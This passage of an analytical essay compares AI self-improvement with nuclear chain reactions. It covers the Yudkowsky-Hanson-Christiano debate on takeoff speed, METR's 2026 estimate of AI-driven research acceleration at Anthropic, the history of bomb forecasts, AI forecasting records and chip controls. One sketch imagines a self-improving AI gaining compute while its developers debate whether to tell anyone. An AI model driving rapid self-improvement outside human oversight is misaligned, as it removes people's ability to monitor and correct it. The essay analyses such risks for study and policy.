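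Another difference is that an improvement in AI isn't used up. A neutron causes at most one fission and is gone, so the reaction in a pile below critical size dies away when the supply of stray neutrons stops. A better training method can go on helping researchers for years. AI progress below the threshold would therefore slow in percentage terms, but it would not die away.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out a third difference in 2008. Physicists can calculate how the reaction in a pile will grow because every fission is the same event, but discoveries are all different. Nobody can repeat the step that led Newton to calculus and get a calculus twice as powerful, and an AI can't repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code. Yudkowsky accepted that self-improving AI would not be "directly analogous to a uranium heap", but thought that if improvements led to one another regularly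 enough, it would still make sense to ask how many further improvements each one causes on average.

One reader of the post objected that the story of the pile didn't contradict Hanson. It showed that a cycle can produce a sudden change, but Hanson could accept that and still think such a change unlikely in AI. Another reader defended Yudkowsky but admitted that, unlike Fermi, he had not yet produced a model that put numbers on his prediction. Both comments are fair, and the second still applies. The growth model gives AI researchers an equation, but they don't know r as accurately as they need to.

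In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the original posts, Hanson discusses his own historical case, Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who work on them. But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

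Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He accepted that tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, but he thought such bursts usually run out. In his view, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that one difference was how quickly a project's output becomes an input to it. Engelbart's tools made his colleagues faster at some tasks but no more intelligent. A system that improves the intelligence doing the research feeds its gains back into that research more directly. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's failure as decisive, though AI researchers can still run short of compute, data or good ideas.

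### How long AI stays mediocre at improving itself

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about mediocre self-improvement is mostly about how long that stage would last. Yudkowsky compared piles with a k of 0.999 and 1.001 to argue that it would be short. In their 2021 exchange, he pointed out that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one, "one hour earlier".

The activity of the two piles eventually differs greatly, but the difference takes time to develop. Suppose both start with no activity and receive the same supply of stray neutrons, and each generation lasts 0.1 seconds. After one minute, the pile with a k of 1.001 is less than twice as active as the other. After ten minutes, it is about 400 times as active. Near the threshold, a large difference takes hundreds or thousands of generations to appear. If a generation of AI research took months, that might be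 longer than a human lifetime. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also requires AI to pass well beyond the threshold or to go through generations very quickly.

The pile in Chicago took an hour to go from almost critical to critical mainly because people were moving a rod a few inches at a time. They could have finished sooner or waited until the next day. AI has no comparable control that takes it from mediocre to great. Researchers have to make discoveries to get there, and the physics of the pile can't be used to predict how long that will take.

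Yudkowsky also compared AI development with human history. Humans took about 10,000 years, an instant on the timescale of evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He inferred that AI might go from mediocre to great in a month, or possibly an hour. This requires AI development to outpace human history by roughly as much as human history outpaced evolution. If AI still has to wait for experiments and new data centres, the speedup will be much smaller.

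Yudkowsky also sketched how the change might look from inside a company. An AI helps with a dozen experiments, its developers use the next version on itself, and the result is much better at redesigning AI. They give it ten times as much compute while they debate whether to tell anyone. He stressed that this was only one possible path, meant to show that an earlier system can have nearly all the technology of a later one but far less effect. That is possible, but it doesn't establish whether the last few steps take hours or years.

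### Measurements at Anthropic

AI now helps with AI research on a large scale, so this part of the dispute no longer depends entirely on comparisons. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for over eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers,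 the figure fell to 1.4.

METR's best guess is that AI caused perhaps about 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at the company told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon.

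Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster. METR also lists reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, the benchmarks are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

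The arrival of reasoning models is a precedent for that last possibility. Epoch AI found that they were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Their arrival coincided with several changes in training and with greater use of compute to run models. So a new method can double the rate of progress without much help from AI systems doing research. But METR's baseline already includes the first year or so of reasoning models, so their arrival doesn't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025.

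The acceleration exceeded at least some forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also concludes from METR's findings that there is no sign yet of a bottleneck or of strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

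Anthropic's description of its progress changed over the same months. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles overall progress relative to the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic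 stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress, and judges from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. This increase is much smaller than the increase in code because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

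Cotra worked backward from METR's doubling of overall progress to the researcher speed-up it would require. Part of a model's improvement comes from extra training compute, which did not grow faster, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the software speed-up. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

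Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain, but it shows how weak the loop could be even when AI is extremely useful. Researchers work ten times as fast, yet the models improve only about twice as fast. AI would have to help more and more just to sustain that pace, because the remaining ideas would keep getting harder. But the models providing that help would also be improving twice as fast. Cotra thinks the effect could compound very rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

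Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half after allowing for growth in research compute. If AI makes researchers much more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling software progress would require 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled.

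This matters for the threshold because the r in the simple model assumes a fixed supply of compute. If Anthropic needed much more compute to double its pace, its experience is weaker evidence of what AI could do by improving software alone. Tadepalli also sees the need for compute as a reason for regulators to restrict research compute. The extra compute could still be part of a wider loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips. That loop would run much more slowly, since data centres take years to build.

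Yudkowsky's average multiplication factor, k, can also be applied to METR's result. If human researchers are like the stray neutrons, the speed-up from AI should equal 1 ÷ (1 − k). METR's central figure is 1.9, with 80% of the increase due to AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That gives a k of roughly 0.4, while a tenfold speed-up would give 0.9. The comparison is crude, because AI improvements last, unlike neutrons, but on this reading Anthropic was well short of a chain reaction in October 2026.

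These findings favour Christiano on one point, because AI that is useful but limited at improving AI has now existed at Anthropic for about a year, much longer than the hour or month Yudkowsky suggested. Yudkowsky could answer that today's AI has not yet reached even the mediocre stage, since people still direct the most important work. A long period of limited help also doesn't show that the next stage will come gradually. Activity in a nuclear pile rises slowly while people are bringing it to the critical threshold, however long that takes.

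### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). It reported this in October 2026, when it released a model called Gemini 4 Argon along with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index, but the company credited this to more compute and investment.

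The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he was speaking to the *Financial Times* and did not claim the process could run without people. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

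Both accounts can be true. AI might be doing a large share of the work at Google while that work gets harder, so that the company needs AI's help just to keep up its old pace. The newer models may also have helped more than the ones Google assessed in October. But in these reports Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up. Four releases in five weeks is poor evidence of a speed-up, because a company can release several versions of a model without advancing any faster.

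The October finding is more useful for judging whether AI has passed a threshold, since it concerns the measured rate of progress. It also fits METR's lower figure for all developers combined. If both companies' measurements are right, AI can write most of a laboratory's code without noticeably speeding up the laboratory's progress, and a speed-up at one laboratory doesn't mean the rest of the industry has had one.

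Neither company has published how long each round of its research takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proposes that governments could require leading laboratories to report these times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the times fell quickly, regulators would have a sign of acceleration that doesn't depend on their choice of benchmark.

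## How much warning did the bomb give, and how much would AI give?

Nuclear physicists knew from early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, more than six years before Hiroshima. Most other people did not know anyone was building one until August 1945. Outsiders can see far more of AI development than they could of the Manhattan Project, so they would probably learn of a sudden gain sooner. But AI researchers have no theory for predicting when one will happen, and forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI.

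### What Rutherford called moonshine

Writers who expect sudden gains in AI often cite the bomb as something experts failed to foresee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, recalls that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, in the usual account, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. Russell concludes that the gap between an expert's denial and the insight that overturns it may be a matter of hours, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested centuries for AI.

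Rutherford was right about the kind of experiment he was discussing, which used beams of protons. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used much more energy than it produced. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the report in *The Times* of him making this point.

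*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a fuller version of the remark, in which Rutherford limits his dismissal of atomic power to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. The reports in *The Times* and *Nature* lack that qualification.

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford feared a nuclear weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy. Some of Rutherford's other remarks fit this theory. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. But he also told an old friend in a letter not to worry, because if atoms could be made to disintegrate, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and the simplest reading is that he believed this.

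Other scientists had been giving warnings for thirty years. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator, and in 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs. Soddy also saw that an explosion would require the break-up of one atom to set off the next, which does not happen in radioactive decay. His warning was sound, but anyone who acted on it in 1903 would have waited 42 years for the first bomb.

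Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from Rutherford in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He suggests that atomic power seemed absurd in 1933 because splitting atoms by hand was so laborious, and that AI researchers make the same mistake when they judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels. The fuller quotation supports him, because Rutherford was describing the tools of 1933. His statement was accurate about those tools but a poor guide to what better ones could do. Neutrons, which his colleague James Chadwick had identified in 1932, were a better tool because a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons.

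### Szilard gives up

Russell's "hours" are much too short. Szilard's idea was that a large enough lump of an element would sustain a chain reaction if the element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, but he didn't know of any such element. His 1934 patent application described a reaction that alternated between carbon and beryllium and depended on a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had observed. British physicists thought his scheme unworkable, and Weart confirms in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind.

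On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing his patent on the nuclear chain reaction, because he couldn't make the process work. That month, Hahn and Strassmann found the barium that revealed fission. Szilard heard about fission in January and cancelled his letter by telegram.

More than five years passed between Rutherford's dismissal and a workable route to a chain reaction, which came from an experiment that neither man had foreseen. This version is less neat than Russell's, but it better supports the claim that breakthroughs arrive without notice, because the person who had thought longest about chain reactions gave up on them just as that experiment was done.

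Szilard got the scale right. In the mid-1930s he warned the British government of a small chance of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Little Boy's yield was about 3,400 times its weight in TNT. But even in 1939, he could not have said when the bomb would be built. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* and decline to predict when dangerous AI will arrive for the same reason.

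### What Fermi meant by ten per cent

In early 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that work on fission should stay secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

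The story of Fermi's doubt comes from recollections that Szilard recorded years later. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay cites it as a case of an expert who was 90% sure that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible three years before he achieved one himself. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument Fermi could have had, and suggest that the idea may simply have felt crazy to him.

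Fermi had a reason for his guess of ten per cent. According to Weart, he doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, and nobody had yet measured how many it released. He had thought of a chain reaction independently of Szilard, and by one account had estimated the size of the hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. He also set up an experiment to measure the neutrons. By mid-March, about six weeks after Fermi's guess, the physicists at Columbia University had the first good evidence. They estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look just possible.

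Yudkowsky and Soares also get some of the history wrong. They conflate 1933 and 1939, calling Hitler Germany's "new chancellor" when Fermi hears the idea. Fermi won the argument over publication in the spring of 1939, though they write that he lost it. He had agreed to a delay, but he insisted on publishing once a French team had reported its own neutron findings, and the head of his department sided with him. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe him as a sceptic almost until the Chicago pile, although by the summer of 1939 he and Szilard were inclined to believe that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction. A colleague then pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons.

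Some of the other famous quotations are no more reliable. Yudkowsky believes Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he has no citation. According to his 2017 essay, Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, while the book's website gives the figure as a thousand years.

A single case can't show whether ten per cent was a bad estimate, since events with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Rabi's reply holds whether or not the estimate was good. The anecdote is better evidence about how to treat a modest risk of disaster than about how often experts underestimate new technology.

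Doubts about a bomb were better founded than doubts about a chain reaction. Bohr, Fermi and the French team all thought that a weapon was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart points out that they were entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of several tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large amount of uranium-235.

### Six hundred grams or a ton

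In early 1940 Frisch, by then working in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen if someone had a lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for critical mass a few months earlier but had not put numbers into it.

Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, first estimated how far a neutron would travel in the metal before it hit a nucleus, which came to 2.6 centimetres. Under their assumptions, the critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or about 2.1 centimetres. They took the density to be 15 grams per cubic centimetre, so the mass was:

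4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams and suggested using about a kilogram for a bomb. In a covering paper, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they put a bomb's force at 1,000 tons of dynamite and warned that it would probably destroy the centre of a big city and leave dangerous radiation behind.

The modern value for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of 77. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to their guess about how large a target each nucleus presents to a fast neutron. The guess was far too high, which made the neutrons' calculated paths too short and the sphere too small. The real sphere has only about four times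 the radius they calculated, but the error in mass was much larger because mass grows with the cube of the radius. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound. They had asked the right question, and their answer persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously.

German physicists seem to have erred in the other direction. After Germany surrendered, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, at first doubted that the bomb was atomic. He said he had thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Within about a week he had worked out a much more accurate figure. But a German army report of 1942 had already given a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, which includes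 the right answer, so historians still dispute what the physicists believed during the war.

The Germans made a clearer mistake about graphite. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons it absorbed and got too high a figure, probably because his samples were impure. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi and a colleague had found in 1940 that graphite would work, but kept the result secret.

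Heisenberg's estimate of the critical mass, about a ton, was more than 1,500 times Frisch and Peierls's, though all three men knew about fission. Physicists knew early on from theory that there was a threshold and how to calculate it, but they needed measurements to find out where it was. Fermi could announce beforehand which movement of the control rod would start the Chicago pile only because his team had already tested many smaller piles.

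### A public warning that went out of date

The public had warning of the bomb. Badash and colleagues found that the possibility of a nuclear bomb was common knowledge in 1939. In February of that year, one news agency ran a headline about an explosive chain reaction. But most physicists expected that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

Szilard tried to organise a ban on publishing anything about the neutrons from fission. He failed, partly because the French physicist Frédéric Joliot believed in open science and assumed that somebody else would publish if he didn't. A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Of the main discoveries behind the bomb that Weart lists, scientists had by then published all those made up to March 1939, including the number of neutrons per fission and the importance of uranium-235. They kept back the findings that turned a distant possibility into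 a practical project: that graphite would work in a reactor, that reactors could make plutonium, and that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235.

A newspaper reader who concluded in 1939 that a bomb was decades away agreed with the experts, but had no way to learn a year later that they had changed their minds. The government then hid a wartime project that employed hundreds of thousands of people. The public's surprise in August 1945 is evidence that the government kept the secret well, but it is little evidence that nobody could have predicted the bomb.

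Secrecy can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

AI companies also withhold information, but so far for months rather than years. OpenAI disclosed that its loss was falling faster about nine months after the change began, and Anthropic let METR report the company's acceleration but withheld much of the evidence. In both cases the public learned that progress had sped up but not exactly why, whereas in 1943 it would have learned neither.

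### Building without Fermi's theory

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's experiment was reasonably safe because he understood it. They list the precautions he lacked, such as a containment building, and argue that no inspector or rulebook could have replaced his theory. Even good theory can fail, as it did in the Castle Bravo test, which was three times as powerful as its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would do nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile.

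They also imagine a dialogue about a world without Fermi. One character sees no reason to stop stacking uranium while scientists can't agree where the danger begins. The other answers that people should worry more if leading scientists warn of a lethal explosion and nobody can calculate when it will start.

Fermi knew that the pile would become critical at about the 57th layer, so he could add the first 50 without fear. Suppose a builder knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in the first hundred layers and thought each equally likely. The risk of reaching it would be 1 in 100 at the first layer and would rise with each safe layer, to 1 in 44 at the 57th.

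The result holds only if the builder knows there is a threshold. If there might not be one, each safe layer also makes it a little more likely that the pile is harmless. AI researchers are in the second position because nobody knows whether self-improving AI has a threshold that matters. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution where a mistake would do great harm, but it doesn't make a jump more likely.

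### Watching instead of predicting

Measurement might partly make up for the missing theory. Physicists first tested an atomic bomb three weeks before Hiroshima, at a secret site. AI companies release new models every few months, and customers and independent testers try them right away. If someone found a much better way to build AI, early versions would probably raise test scores and sales before anyone had a system far beyond human ability.

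Whether frequent testing would give good warning depends on what kind of progress is still needed. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 comes up, so even a good forecaster can't see the end approaching. The discovery of fission was like this, but anyone allowed inside the factories being built at Oak Ridge could see how much work remained. If AGI needs only more of what companies already do, testing should give good warning, but if it needs a discovery like the simple core of intelligence that Byrnes expects, testing today's models will do little to predict when somebody will make it.

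Yudkowsky mainly argues that even good evidence may not lead people to act. In a 1968 experiment he describes, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expects that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to argument, like the smoke. For instance, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

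Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so it might help to agree in advance on what would count as an alarm for AI. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of its rate of progress is an attempt at this. That alarm went off in November 2026, but only after three months in which people could argue about whether it should.

### How the forecasts turned out

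Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80% on a test of common sense, where the best scored 50% to 60%. A few months later, a new method scored up to 70%, which was still short of 80% but probably much closer than the researcher had expected.

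Forecasters have since made many more predictions that others can check. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. Between 2021 and 2023, the expected date for the first general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033.

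One of the clearest tests since then concerns forecasting itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of regular contests on Metaculus between professional forecasters and bots. The professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 in the next three. These figures are too uncertain to show that the gap really grew, but they gave no sign that it was about to close. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, which makes Cowen's forecast look far better than Silver's.

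This is a problem for anyone who relies on continuous measurement, because a large gap almost disappeared in little more than a year even though the organisers tested the bots regularly and published the results. But the measurements did reveal the change soon after it happened, whereas the public had no comparable information about the bomb in 1945.

Not all forecasts have been too cautious. FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expect AGI relatively soon, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes its latest dates as only slightly earlier than the previous ones. People tend to remember the predictions that AI beat, and a list of only those would exaggerate how often AI surprises forecasters.

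The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

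The groups disagreed more about what would come next. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is only 2.6 times the length of the tasks Mythos could already manage.

The panel used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The typical expert was very unsure of the date, giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century lowers the experts' figures to roughly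 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Few people changed their minds much over nine months of rapid progress. The institute had first asked them in mid-2025 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and 74% later gave an answer within a point of their first. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity rose from 38% to 53%.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain such a wide spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's early surveys and wrote long explanations. In a 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cites, researchers gave medians of 121 years and 44 years for nearly identical milestones, depending on the wording and order of the questions. Fermi and Szilard could largely settle their disagreement in six weeks because both knew that it depended on the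 number of neutrons per fission, which they could measure. AI researchers have not agreed on any such number for AGI, and the panel will decide its own question about AGI by a vote.

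## Can AI be held at a physical chokepoint, as fissile material is?

AI can be only partly controlled through a physical chokepoint, a scarce input that a technology cannot do without. Governments can use the supply of advanced chips to limit who trains the most capable AI and how many copies of it they run. But they can do very little about a model once someone has released or stolen it, and reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips each year. Fissile material is a much firmer chokepoint because a bomb needs kilograms of it and, unlike a model, it cannot be copied.

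### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors use a measure called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium.

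The IAEA warns against confusing these quantities, which allow for losses during manufacturing, with critical masses. A designer can use less than the 46 kilograms of uranium-235 in a bare critical sphere by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a neutron-reflecting shell. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the IAEA's figures for weapons-usable material should be about eight times smaller, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would be about one kilogram of plutonium or three of uranium-235.

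A country that has fissile material may be very close to a bomb. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, assuming the country has already tested the process and made all the other parts. It estimates one to three months from spent reactor fuel and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on getting fissile material, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *The price of the Manhattan Project*. He thinks this explains why Germany, which didn't start an industrial programme, was never close to a bomb. He considers the lack of such a programme much more important than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

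More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, with about 12,187 weapons among them at the start of 2026.

Scarce material is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium, but its government has chosen not to build a bomb. Still, the material gives inspectors something to look for. A reader of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued that the one big secret, that a bomb would work, was known by the end of the war, and that efforts to stop the spread of bombs succeed today because enrichment needs unusual equipment and leaves detectable traces.

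*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how the United States uses the chokepoint on fissile material. It has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The nuclear power industry took up reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, when people feared a shortage of cheap uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Klyman and Piliero therefore go too far when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. The line between civilian and military material is blurred in places, but inspectors manage because they can still weigh the material on both sides.

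### Chips, machines and power

Klyman and Piliero see one important similarity between AI and the bomb, in that both need finite physical inputs. Training and running an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute supply. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and they depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Power is scarce too. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and a new grid connection can take years.

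Some people want to regulate AI at this point in the supply chain. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. He thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the hardware and chipmakers could build security features into the chips.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that nuclear-style arms control can work for AI. Arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that other countries can see, and she expects advanced AI to offer none. Her objection is strongest for the models themselves and weaker for chips and data centres, which are physical objects that a government can count.

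A bigger problem for chip controls is that compute has no equivalent of a critical mass. A country with half the plutonium it needs has no bomb, while a developer with half as many chips as the leader has a slightly worse model. With the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, halving the training compute raises a model's avoidable loss by only about 7%. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander suggests that people remember the race for nuclear weapons because they are a "binary technology" that a country either has or doesn't have.

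The chips needed for a given ability also fall quickly, about sixfold a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. If controls hold a developer to a fraction f of the compute that the leader used for its latest model, the developer can match that model after roughly:

ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(6) years

A developer with a tenth of the compute is delayed by 1.3 years, and one with a hundredth by 2.6 years. If efficiency improves only 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply, the delays are 3.1 and 6.2 years. The formula assumes that the developer has access to the same improvements as everyone else, and the leader will have advanced further in the meantime. Chip controls can therefore delay a developer by one to several years, which may be very valuable, but a compute limit becomes less effective over time unless governments keep lowering it. A cap of 10^26 operations on training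 would already have failed to block most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

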